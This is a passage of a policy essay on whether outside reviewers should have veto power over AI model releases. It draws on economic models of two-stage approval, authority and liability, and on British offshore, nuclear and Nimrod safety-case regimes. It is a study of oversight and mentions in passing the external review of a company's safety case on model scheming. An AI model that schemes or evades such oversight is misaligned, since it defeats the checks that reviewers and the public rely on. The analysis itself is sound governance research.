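OpenAI presented the November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company maintains internal controls, and an outside auditor examines them and reports to a committee of the company's board. Trump said he would also name someone to oversee the accord. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

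Reporting to the board has some advantages over publication. Directors can see everything the auditor saw, without redactions, and they have the authority to overrule the chief executive. After a written warning, they would also find it hard to claim later that they had not known. But the committee is part of the company, and the accord gives the auditor no vote on what happens next. If the committee ignores the auditor, the public may never find out there was a warning.

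A public promise may have some legal force even if the accord has none. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public commitment can count as deception. Facebook settled with the Commission in 2012 over charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. To bring a similar case against an AI developer, the Commission would have to show that the promise was specific enough to break and that it mattered to customers. "Employee-level access" is reasonably specific, but showing that people chose ChatGPT because of it would be harder. The Commission also answers to an administration that has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

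Even if the Commission won a case, it would do little about a dangerous model. The developers promised to give evaluators access and, within limits, to let them publish, but not to follow their recommendations. The Commission could hold a company to the access it offered, but it would have no broken promise to act on if the company heard a reviewer's objections and released the model anyway.

None of the published terms lets a reviewer stop a training run, the internal use of a model or a release. The only veto mentioned in Anthropic's terms for METR is one over METR's findings, which Anthropic says it does not have. An assessor who objects can publish a criticism, complain about a redaction or report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. It can also withdraw, but then it loses access to the next model. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks,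 in early 2027. Transluce is to learn how test results inform decisions to release a model, but it will have no say in those decisions.

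## What theory predicts when a second body can say no

Since today's outside reviewers can't stop a release, their work gives little evidence of what a veto would change. Economists have modeled similar arrangements since the 1980s. Their models are about business projects, subordinates and accidents, but they help explain when a second approval makes a decision safer and when it backfires.

### Two approvals instead of one

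Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, assume that everyone who judges projects sometimes rejects good ones and accepts bad ones. They compare a "polyarchy", in which two firms judge a project separately and it goes ahead if either accepts it, with a "hierarchy", in which it has to pass one bureau and then another. If a single body accepts a given project with probability p, a polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and a hierarchy with probability p². The hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects and also fewer good ones. A reviewer's veto over a developer's releases creates a hierarchy in this sense.

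Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's internal process passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and that a reviewer with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the developer's, gets a veto. Together they pass 90.25% of safe models (0.95 × 0.95) and 4% of unsafe ones (0.20 × 0.20). If 100 of every 1,000 models are unsafe, the developer alone would release 20 unsafe models and block 45 safe ones. Adding the reviewer would prevent 16 of those unsafe releases but block about 43 more safe models.

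Whether that is a good trade depends on the projects about which the two bodies disagree. Let s be the share of models that are safe, G the benefit of releasing a safe one and H the harm from releasing an unsafe one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that a single body passes a safe and an unsafe model. It follows from Sah and Stiglitz's analysis that a second approval is worth having, if the review itself costs nothing, when

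(1 − s) × H × p₂(1 − p₂) > s × G × p₁(1 − p₁).

In the example, an unsafe release has to do at least 2.7 times as much harm as a safe release does good to justify a veto. If only one model in a hundred is unsafe, the ratio rises to about 29. The harm from a model that helps somebody make a pathogen would easily exceed either threshold, while the harm from one that gives poor tax advice probably wouldn't. A veto limited to severe risks is therefore much easier to justify than a veto over releases in general.

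#### If the reviewer sees only the developer's evidence

The drop from 20% to 4% requires the two bodies to make independent mistakes. Of every 100 unsafe models, the developer in the example passes 20. Suppose ten of these get through because the tests missed the danger, and ten because the developer misread tests that did show it. A reviewer that sees only the developer's evidence can't catch the ten with misleading tests. If it catches 80% of the misreadings, two of those still get through, and 12 unsafe models are released instead of four. If misleading tests account for all 20, the veto prevents none of these releases, though it may still block safe models.

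A veto doesn't give the reviewer any new evidence. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case worked mainly from what the company had written, so they could mostly catch mistakes in the reasoning. METR had a chance of catching mistakes in the evidence because it could use test scores from models that Anthropic had not released.

#### If the developer relaxes

So far we have assumed that the developer keeps the same standard after a reviewer is added. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, when each body chooses its own standard, the bureaus in a hierarchy choose laxer ones than the firms in a polyarchy. This is because the lower bureau knows that its decisions will be checked, and the upper bureau sees only what the lower one has already approved. For the same reason, each bureau is laxer than a body that decides alone.

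The bureaus relax their standards because both want to maximise the same profit, and two strict filters in a row would reject too many good projects. As long as they share that aim and each knows how good the other is at screening, relaxing can't leave them worse off than a single body, apart from the cost of the extra review. They could always match the single body by letting one of the two approve everything.

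However, a developer and a reviewer may have different aims, and the developer may overestimate the reviewer. Suppose a developer with no reviewer passes 20% of unsafe models, and a weak reviewer is then added that passes 60% of the unsafe models it sees. If the developer still passes 20%, then 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% get through. If the developer relaxes and passes 40%, then 24% get through, which is more than with no reviewer. Adding the reviewer makes the result worse whenever the developer starts passing more than a third of unsafe models.

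This reversal can't happen with a good reviewer. If the reviewer, using its own evidence, passes only 20% of unsafe models, then no more than 20% will be approved even if the developer approves everything. The risk comes mainly from giving a veto to a reviewer that is worse at catching unsafe models than the developer was.

### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

A reviewer with a veto may not use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss who knows little about a project will usually approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

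In their model, a principal (such as a board of directors) and an agent (such as management) choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates them.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | The principal's gain from her favourite project |
| b | The agent's gain from his favourite project |
| α | The share of B that the principal can expect from the agent's favourite |
| β | The share of b that the agent can expect from the principal's favourite |
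| E | The probability that the principal finds out what the projects are worth, which rises with her effort |
| e | The same probability for the agent, which measures his effort |
| g(e) | What that effort costs the agent |

Suppose first that the principal has the right to decide. With probability E she is informed and picks her favourite, which gives the agent βb on average. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal and he gets b. His expected payoff is

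Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e).

More effort raises the middle term at a rate of (1 − E)b, so he works until the marginal cost of effort reaches that rate.

If the agent has the right to decide, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed. When only the principal is informed, he follows her suggestion. His expected payoff becomes

eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e),

and extra effort now brings him (1 − βE)b.

If g(e) = e²/2, the marginal disutility of effort is e. With b = 0.8, E = 0.5 and α = β = 0.5, the agent's effort is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 without the right to decide and 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 with it. The difference is E(1 − β)b, the chance that the principal is informed multiplied by what the agent loses on average if she gets her way. If the two want the same thing (β = 1), he works equally hard in both cases. This calculation holds E fixed, but in the full model a principal who gives up the right to decide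 also investigates less, which raises the agent's effort further.

The principal can do better by keeping her right, even though the agent then works less. Leaving aside the cost of her own investigation, she expects 0.6B in the example if she keeps the right and 0.5B if she gives it away. She would need to trust his choices much more to do better by giving it away. With α = 0.9 and everything else as before, she expects 0.68B if she keeps the right and 0.74B if she gives it away.

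#### A regulator and a developer

Part of the model fits well if the regulator is the principal and the developer is the agent. The developer knows far more about its own AI model than the regulator does, and a regulator with too many cases or too little time will tend to approve what it receives. Aghion and Tirole list both overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to the subordinate. Some regulators also hand approval work back to the company, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing.

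Their analysis of communication is more worrying for supporters of a veto. Suppose the agent has information that would make the principal's investigation easier. If he has the right to decide, he always gains from a better-informed principal. If she has that right, he gains only when β is greater than e. In the example, β is 0.5 and e is 0.4, so he would share the information. If β were 0.3, he would keep it to himself. A veto may therefore give a developer a reason to withhold evidence when the developer and the regulator want very different things. Anthropic might give METR less access if METR could block a release. A law that creates a veto probably also has to compel disclosure.

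The model fits less well in other respects. Its principal can impose her own favourite project, while a reviewer with a veto can only say no. The agent's effort in the model also goes into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with embezzlement or tax evasion, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking always improves behaviour. Hiding a bad test result is like embezzlement, but looking for a danger nobody has thought of takes initiative. A powerful reviewer could therefore make a developer more honest about known tests but less inclined to invent new ones.

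Another difference favours a veto. An uninformed principal in the basic model approves everything because the agent's favourite project never harms her, but an unsafe AI model could do enormous harm to the public. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one project would cause the principal a loss. She can then refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her checkable evidence that rules out the harmful project. This is close to what a safety case is supposed to do. A regulator that starts out uninformed can still make good use of a veto if it puts the burden of proof on the developer and can verify what the developer submits.

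Another of their footnotes describes an agent who already knows of a project that benefits him and harms the principal. If he is free to choose it, he has less reason to look for anything better. Suppose it is worth 0.6 to him. Finding a project worth 0.8 then gains him only 0.2, so his effort falls to 0.2, half of what it was when the principal made the decision. Aghion and Tirole propose forbidding the harmful project or making it subject to a veto. A developer with a profitable model that it has barely studied is in a similar position, and a veto over releases that lack adequate evidence could make it work harder on safety.

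### Approval beforehand and liability afterwards

How hard a developer works on safety also depends on what it expects to pay if a model does harm. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm spends x on care, has an accident with probability p(x) and then causes harm h. Society would like it to minimise x + p(x)h. A firm that faces only lawsuits instead minimises

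x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where q is the chance that its victims sue and y is the value of its assets. It spends too little if victims may not sue or if the harm could exceed what it owns. A safety regulation doesn't have this weakness, but the regulator in the model cannot tell which firms are the most dangerous. It has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others.

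Shavell gives an example in which firms could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The best standard without liability requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms also face lawsuits, the best standard depends on how seriously they take that threat:

| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best standard when liability also applies |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 |
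| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 |

The regulator can lower the standard to $70 when the threat of liability is strongest, because most firms will spend more than that anyway. Liability adds nothing when the threat is weakest.

The lower standard works only if victims can still sue a firm that has met it. Shavell says the law generally allows such suits, although the rules for approved drugs and medical devices are more complicated. If approval ended liability in the first row, every firm, even the most dangerous, would cut its spending to $70. The regulator would have to raise the standard back to $86.12 and would lose the benefit of what firms know about their own risks.

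Liability for the worst risks from AI probably resembles the last row. The harm could exceed even a very rich company's assets, and victims might not be able to prove that a model contributed to it. Those are good reasons to regulate before harm occurs, but they also mean that the regulator can't count on lawsuits to make up for its own mistakes.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives a reason to combine liability with regulation even when firms can pay in full and victims always sue. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if a court decides that it took too little care, and the firm has to guess how much care the court will require. It minimises C(x) + A(x)R(x), where x is the level of care, C the cost of that care, A the expected harm from accidents and R the probability that the court will demand more care than the firm took.

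If the line between enough care and too little is fairly clear, a little extra care greatly reduces a firm's chance of losing in court, and firms tend to spend too much on it. If the line is very unclear, extra care hardly changes that chance, and they spend too little. Kolstad and colleagues give the example of a new technology such as genetic engineering for an unclear line. In their model, a minimum standard set in advance always makes firms more careful, so it is useful where they would spend too little and harmful where they already spend too much. Where it is useful, it should generally be lower than the ideal level of care, because the fear of lawsuits leads firms to take more care than the standard requires.

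Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment under the same title, pointed out a gap in the proof. The formula uses the average harm from all accidents, but a firm pays only for those in which the court finds it negligent, and these may be worse than average. The result holds under mild additional assumptions, for example that courts set damages equal to the harm expected beforehand and that the chance of an accident doesn't depend on whatever makes the court's standard uncertain.

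Courts have had few chances to settle how much care frontier AI developers owe the public, so the case for adding prior regulation looks strong. But Kolstad and colleagues also assume that everyone knows exactly what the regulation requires. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research suggests that AI regulators would find it hard to make their requirements that clear.

### Guards who rely on one another

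After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the plants less secure. An extra guard might be working with the terrorists. Guards might put in less effort because they expect others to do the job, which Sagan called social shirking. People who feel safer might also take more risks.

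Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined the numbers Sagan had used to illustrate shirking. A single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of everyone. At six guards, nobody does anything. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard would reduce the others' effectiveness by a proportion, such as 15% or 5% of what it had been. The choice makes a great difference to the chance that at least one guard does the job:

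| Number of guards | Minus 15 points each time | Minus 15% each time | Minus 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second guard helps under all three assumptions, including Sagan's own. Relaxation alone is therefore a weak argument against giving a developer one competent outside reviewer. It is a better argument against having many embedded evaluators, auditors and regulators who each assume that another has read the evidence. A second approval made things worse in the earlier example because the reviewer was much weaker than the developer, while the guards in this table are all equally good.

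Adding guards can also make each one more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they had no hope of winning, and Bunn expected a larger force to be more willing to fight. Similarly, a developer's safety staff might press an objection harder if they knew an outsider with a veto would take it seriously.

Evidence on the size of these effects is poor. Bunn wrote in 2004 that no public data existed on how strongly guards relax as their number grows. He cited interviews, though, suggesting that some plants had met the new security demands by making guards work longer hours, hiring less carefully and holding down pay. A law that suddenly required outside reviewers for every advanced model could have similar effects, because few people are qualified. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a security system and found support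 for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. But the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows what follows from them, not how real guards behave.

Bunn proposed getting better data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear plants, but cautioned that guards know when an exercise is taking place and may shirk less than usual. An independent team could run a similar test on safety cases. It would plant known flaws in a sample of them and count how many the developer's staff find, first when they believe they are the only check and then when they expect an outside review. Giving the same cases to the outside reviewer would show whether it is closer to the reviewer that passes 20% of unsafe models or the one that passes 60%.

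## British offshore, nuclear and military safety cases

British regulators have been able to stop work they consider unsafe on nuclear sites since about 1960 and, through safety cases, on oil platforms since the 1990s. The Ministry of Defence also adopted safety cases, but it had no single independent regulator for its aircraft until after one of its planes caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing everyone aboard.

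### Offshore oil and gas

On 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept producing into the connected pipelines, which fed the fire, and 167 people died.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. Inspectors from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production, had visited the platform in the month before the disaster, and Cullen found that their inspections were too superficial to reveal obvious faults. The first of his 106 recommendations was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. He thought the main purpose of a safety case was for the company to satisfy itself that its operations were safe, and that convincing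 the regulator came second.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, took over responsibility for offshore safety in April 1991. The first safety case regulations followed in 1992 and gave existing platforms time to comply. After November 1995 it became an offence to operate an installation without a case that HSE had approved, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*.

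#### What the regulator accepts

The rules now in force are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. They place the main duties on a "duty holder", either the operator of a production platform or the owner of a mobile installation such as a drilling rig. A platform's operator must submit its safety case at least six months before the platform starts work, which may not happen until the regulator has accepted the case. A rig's owner must submit one at least three months before moving the rig into place. For oil and gas, the regulator is HSE acting jointly with a government minister. This partnership has been called the Offshore Major Accident Regulator since Britain left the European Union, according to HSE's *Safety Cases*.

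The safety case must show that the company has an adequate management system and proper arrangements for auditing it, and that it has identified every hazard that could lead to a major accident. It must also evaluate the risks from those hazards and explain how the company will control them. The regulator comments on a new platform's design well before the operator submits the safety case, while changes are still fairly cheap, and the operator must take those comments into account in the safety case.

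Acceptance of a safety case makes it lawful to operate the platform, but doesn't certify that the platform is safe. The regulator judges whether the arrangements it describes would be good enough if the company carried them out. A company could describe excellent maintenance and then neglect it, so the regulations separately require it to follow the procedures in its case. If something the company does significantly increases the risk of a major accident, it must reduce that risk as far as is reasonably practicable, stop the activity if necessary, and notify the regulator within 24 hours of taking these measures.

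The regulator must accept the operator's safety case for the platform as a whole. But for a single well, the company usually has to give only 21 days' notice before drilling, and it may go ahead unless the regulator objects. A company may drill many wells under one accepted safety case, so requiring formal acceptance for each well would create far more work for the regulator.

The regulator's power continues after acceptance. A company must thoroughly review its safety case at least every five years and get the regulator's acceptance for any material revision. The regulator can also order revisions if it explains why each one is necessary and allows at least 28 days. If it rejects the company's revisions, it can suspend the safety case, and the installation must then stop operating. It can also prohibit operation by notifying the company that it considers the proposed precautions against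 a major accident insufficient.

#### Who answers for an accident

Breaking these rules is punishable under the 2015 regulations by up to two years in prison, a fine or both. The regulations do not list the regulator's acceptance of a safety case as a defence. A company that departed from its safety case has a defence if it proves that following the procedure would have been worse for people's safety and that it had no time to revise the case. It also has a defence if somebody else failed in a legal duty to cooperate and the company had taken every reasonable precaution. The regulator commits no offence if it fails to carry out its duties under the regulations.

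Each installation must also have a verifier, an independent and competent person or firm that examines the equipment on which safety depends. Verifiers may not examine work they have been responsible for, and they must be independent enough of the company's management to stay objective. However, the company selects the verifier, and the verifier can't block anything. The company must record the verifier's reservations about the verification scheme and take "appropriate action" after each report. When it submits its safety case, it must state, after considering those reports and reservations, that its list of critical equipment and its maintenance plans are suitable.

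A company prosecuted over verification can defend itself by proving that an outsider was at fault and that the company took all reasonable precautions. The outsider may then face prosecution instead. The defence doesn't apply to operating without an accepted safety case.

Offshore verification has sometimes become a check on paperwork. HSE (2025) reports that verifiers often confirm only that the company has done its own checks, not that the equipment is in good condition. Companies have also failed to tell verifiers about critical faults, and some have not complied with their safety cases, particularly on ageing installations. The safety case held by the regulator may therefore describe a platform as being in better condition than it is.

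#### How a company challenges a refusal

If the regulator refuses to accept a company's safety case, the company can appeal to the Secretary of State, a government minister. The minister appoints someone else to decide the appeal, which is sensible because the minister is half of the regulator. Either side can insist on a hearing. The regulator must send its arguments at least 21 days before the hearing, both sides can call and cross-examine witnesses, and the company normally speaks first and last. The refusal stays in force throughout, so the company can't start operating while its appeal is pending.

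The regulations don't set a standard of review, which would specify how wrong the regulator has to be to lose an appeal. The appointed person can consider new evidence and give directions to carry out the decision, which suggests that they judge the case afresh and don't only check for legal errors. A successful appeal could therefore replace the regulator's refusal with an acceptance.

Companies can also appeal against suspensions, orders to revise and other restrictions. Workers and the public have no equivalent appeal against an acceptance and would have to seek judicial review, in which a court mainly considers whether the decision was lawful. All appeal hearings are private, so even a dispute over a serious danger may attract little attention.

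### Nuclear sites

The law specifies when a company operating offshore needs the regulator's acceptance, but on nuclear sites the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) decides much of this itself under the conditions of each site's licence. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces all 36 standard conditions.

Suppose the licence holder wants to replace the electronics controlling the pumps that cool a reactor. Condition 22 requires it to have arrangements for controlling such modifications. These must classify modifications by their importance for safety and, where appropriate, divide the work into stages. The new electronics would fall into a high class because a fault could stop the cooling. The company makes this classification itself, and if it classifies a dangerous change too low, the change could escape closer checking. ONR can require the company to submit the classification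 scheme for approval.

The company's engineers then write a safety case for the change. Condition 14 requires arrangements for the "production and assessment of safety cases". For important changes, company specialists who had no part in the project usually take part in the assessment. They might ask whether the same software error could stop every pump at once, and send the case back if it doesn't adequately address this. The industry calls this independent nuclear safety assessment, although the assessors work for the company.

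#### The committee and the hold point

The case next goes to the company's nuclear safety committee if ONR or the company's own arrangements require it. Condition 13 sets out how this committee works. It must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the company's operations. It cannot meet with fewer than five members or without an independent one. The company appoints the members, but ONR can have one removed by notifying the company that it disagrees with the appointment. Together, the members must be able to "advise the licensee authoritatively and, so far as is reasonably practicable, independently".

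The committee can only give advice. If it recommends another month of tests on the pump electronics, the company may refuse. But the company must "notify ONR as soon as practicable if it is intended to reject" any of the advice, and give its reasons. The word "intended" means that ONR, which can stop the work, should hear about the disagreement before the company acts. ONR also gets a full record of each meeting, including the advice, within 14 days.

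ONR can do so in advance by setting a hold point. Condition 22 then forbids the company to proceed "from one stage to the next of the modification without the consent of ONR". In the example, the company might be free to install the electronics and test them separately, but need consent before connecting them to the pumps. It would send ONR the safety case and the test results. If the inspectors were not satisfied, ONR would withhold consent and the old electronics would stay in use. ONR wouldn't have to design a better system, since the company could revise its proposal or drop it.

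Hold points let ONR concentrate on the changes that matter most, while companies make many smaller modifications without individual permission. If ONR finds a problem later, it can still order a halt, and the company then needs consent to resume. ONR can also modify or withdraw a consent it has already given.

The conditions give ONR several kinds of power, which the handbook marks in different colours:

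| Power | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The company may not take a specified step until ONR says yes | Moving to the next stage of a modification (condition 22) |
| Approval | ONR fixes the content of a document or procedure, and "no alteration or amendment is made to the approved arrangements unless ONR has approved" it | The company's system for controlling modifications (condition 22) |
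| Agreement | ONR permits an exception or extension | ONR may "agree to the temporary suspension of any approved operating rule" (condition 23) |
| Direction | ONR orders the company to act or stop | The company must, if directed, "shut down any plant, operation or process on the site" (condition 31) |
| Specification | ONR decides what a general duty covers | Naming the matters that must go to the safety committee (condition 13) |
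| Notification | ONR formally tells the company something that triggers a duty | Declaring a person unfit to control operations (condition 12) |

Consent to connect the new electronics covers only that step. Approval of the company's system for controlling modifications prevents the company from loosening that system whenever it becomes inconvenient. A direction goes further than a veto, because ONR can use it to order a shutdown that the company never proposed.

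#### Why the company stays responsible

The UK Government's *10th CNS UK national report*, written for an international convention on nuclear safety, states that licensees have the primary responsibility for safety under UK law. Nearly every licence condition reflects this by beginning with "the licensee shall", including those that require ONR's consent. Consent allows the licensee to take a step but does not relieve it of its duty to operate safely. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, the licensee must also compensate people for nuclear damage, up to a cap, whether or not it was at fault. It remains liable even if a supplier made the faulty part or ONR consented to its use.

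Putting this responsibility on the company makes sense because its staff run the reactor every day, while an inspector sees only part of the work. It also gives the staff a reason to look for problems that ONR hasn't asked about.

The company needs to understand its own plant for its responsibility to mean much. Condition 36 requires it to maintain "adequate financial and human resources to ensure the safe operation" of the site. It must also assess how reorganisations and staff cuts could affect safety, and ONR can halt these changes. A company may pay a contractor to write a safety case, but it needs people who can tell whether the contractor did it properly. The industry calls such a company an "intelligent customer".

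A leak at Sellafield, in north-west England, shows that a company remains answerable for safety at its plant even when a regulator oversees it. In April 2005 staff discovered that about 83,000 litres of highly radioactive liquid had leaked from a broken pipe in a reprocessing plant. The leak had gone unnoticed for months, but the liquid stayed inside a sealed, steel-lined chamber and hurt nobody. HSE, which then regulated nuclear sites, prosecuted the company that ran the plant, and in 2006 a court fined it £500,000 for breaking its licence conditions. An internal inquiry found that staff had been slow to suspect a leak partly because they thought of the plant as new and unlikely to fail, a complacency that HSE's powers to consent to, approve and halt work had not cured.

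### Nimrod: a safety case that nobody checked properly

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling and reached a pipe carrying very hot air. The danger came from the aircraft's design and later modifications, and had existed for decades.

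The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, should have identified the hazard that later caused a fatal accident. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, did most of the work on the safety case between 2001 and 2004. Its customer, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, completed the final phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister whom the government asked to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident, and that incompetence, complacency and cynicism had ruined it.

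BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". One of these was a fire caused by the hot air pipe. According to Haddon-Cave, the company gave its customer the misleading impression that it had finished the job at meetings in 2004, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained undone. BAE could leave hazards open partly because its reports recommended further work that somebody else would have to do.

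The project team relied on BAE's expertise and did not read the reports carefully. Its leader had delegated the task to a relatively junior person without enough supervision. The team also had QinetiQ's support when it signed off the work, although it had never properly appointed QinetiQ as the independent safety adviser its own plan required. The team later assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated the risk of a fire from the pipe as tolerable.

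QinetiQ never clarified its role. It sent a poorly briefed representative to a critical meeting, did not read BAE's reports, and supported the sign-off anyway. The customer appeared satisfied and the manufacturer claimed to have finished, so an adviser who objected would have had to delay both over documents he had not read.

This closely resembles the social shirking that Sagan had warned about two years before the accident. Each of the three organisations relied on work that the others had not done, although together they looked like three layers of protection. Checking also seemed unnecessary to all three, because the Nimrod had flown for more than thirty years and many people assumed that it was "safe anyway" and that the safety case only had to record this. A veto for QinetiQ would have changed little, because QinetiQ raised no serious objection. It needed a clear task, someone competent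 to do it, and a duty to read the evidence.

#### A regulator and a name

Haddon-Cave thought the Ministry of Defence had made its safety arrangements so complicated that nobody was clearly responsible for them. Years of reorganisation and financial pressure had also distracted senior people from safety. The ministry responded with two reforms that work together.

The Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010, bringing the regulation of military flying under one body, separate from the people who buy and operate aircraft. It writes the safety rules and checks whether units follow them, but it doesn't take over the decision to fly. It has been part of the wider Defence Safety Authority since 2015.

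The second was a chain of named duty holders. For an air force base, the chain typically runs from the station commander to a more senior officer in charge of a group of aircraft, and then to the head of the service. Each is personally responsible for risks to life in the flying under their command, even if a contractor, a project team and an adviser all seemed content. If a duty holder cannot make a risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, they have to stop the activity or refer the risk to the next person in the chain.

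Each reform makes up for a weakness in the other. If the ministry had created only a regulator, commanders could have treated compliance with its rules as proof that an aircraft was safe. If it had only named duty holders, they would have been judging their own risks while under pressure to keep aircraft flying. Naming individuals matters especially in the armed forces, because prosecutors can charge officers but cannot charge the Ministry of Defence under ordinary health and safety law, from which it is immune as part of the Crown.

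Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short and easy to understand, and to involve the people who operate an aircraft more in writing them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", because a team that sets out to write a "safety case" seems to assume from the start that the aircraft is safe, but the ministry kept the old name.

The effect of the reforms is hard to measure. Fatal accidents in British military aviation are so rare that the yearly number varies by chance, and the end of British combat operations in Afghanistan in 2014 changed the kind of flying crews did.

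### What the critics say

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more general version of Haddon-Cave's complaint in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. A reviewer who starts from their argument may do the same. Leveson also objected that companies often write the case after finishing the design, when hazards are expensive to remove. She recommended that analysts try to show that a system is unsafe, and that they start early enough to influence the design.

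Defenders of safety cases can accept most of this criticism and still support their use. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, recommended in *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* (2015) that reviewers look for reasons why an argument might fail. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case did this by trying to show that the model was unsafe. British law also partly answers the objection about timing because it can make companies start early, although it can't make their engineers want to find problems. An offshore operator must send its design to the regulator before it submits the safety case, and a nuclear licence holder needs safety cases from the design phase onwards.

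Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, was more concerned about the regulator. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, some American reformers wanted to adopt the British system. Steinzor argued against this in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011) because the system depends on expert regulators who can judge each company's case individually, and American offshore regulators were short of staff and money. Operators also don't have to publish their safety cases, so outsiders can't easily tell when a regulator has been too lenient. She also disliked the British standard that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", because it lets companies weigh safety against cost.

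The "reasonably practicable" standard is stricter than it sounds. Since a 1949 court case about a death in a coal mine, British employers have had to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. In a criminal trial, the employer has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. Regulators can recover money from the companies they review, which helps with staffing. The British offshore regulator charged about £2.6 million to review the 320 installations that moved to the 2015 rules, or roughly £8,000 each. The move itself cost their owners and operators about £43 million.

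Steinzor's point about secrecy is harder to answer. Workers' safety representatives are entitled to a summary of the safety case, and anyone can report concerns to the regulator in confidence. These provisions help the people most exposed to an explosion, who may also know the most about poor maintenance, but do little for outside experts or coastal communities that might want to challenge the regulator's judgement.

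#### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Those transition costs come from an official review of the offshore rules, Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*. HSE carried it out and concluded that the safety case regime was still "fit for purpose". It based this on surveys that asked whether a safety case is the most effective way to manage major accident hazards offshore:

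| Who answered | Number who answered | Number who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | 21 | 20 |
| Workers' safety representatives | 14 | 12 |
| HSE inspectors | 14 | 13 |

The support from safety representatives carries some weight, since they would be among the first to suffer if the system failed. But the groups are tiny, the inspectors run the system they were judging, and Burger notes that the industry helped to design it. Opinions about the best method also can't show how many accidents it has prevented. The only company respondent who disagreed wrote that the whole management system controls the hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read". Burger gave this view little weight because nobody else expressed it, although people in his workshops and interviews also complained that safety cases kept growing and becoming harder to use.

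The review was less positive about the 2015 changes, which many of those consulted thought had brought only minimal improvements over the 2005 rules. That is weak evidence against safety cases in general, because the 2005 rules already required them and the European Union had modelled its directive on the British system.

Accident records are more encouraging, but they do not prove that safety cases made the difference. Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since it introduced safety cases, and reported oil and gas leaks have fallen since the 1990s. Over the same period, however, companies installed better equipment, new fire and explosion rules came into force, and some old platforms closed. Disasters as large as Piper Alpha were also rare before 1988, so their absence since could partly be luck.

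Between 2004 and 2007 HSE sent inspectors to about a hundred offshore installations to check the condition of valves, pumps and fire-fighting equipment. They found that operators had let equipment important for safety deteriorate on many of the installations, even though each needed an accepted safety case to operate.

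## Boeing 737 MAX: approval powers held inside the manufacturer

British offshore and nuclear inspectors work for the state, but in American aviation the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking that the law assigns to the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied heavily on such employees when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

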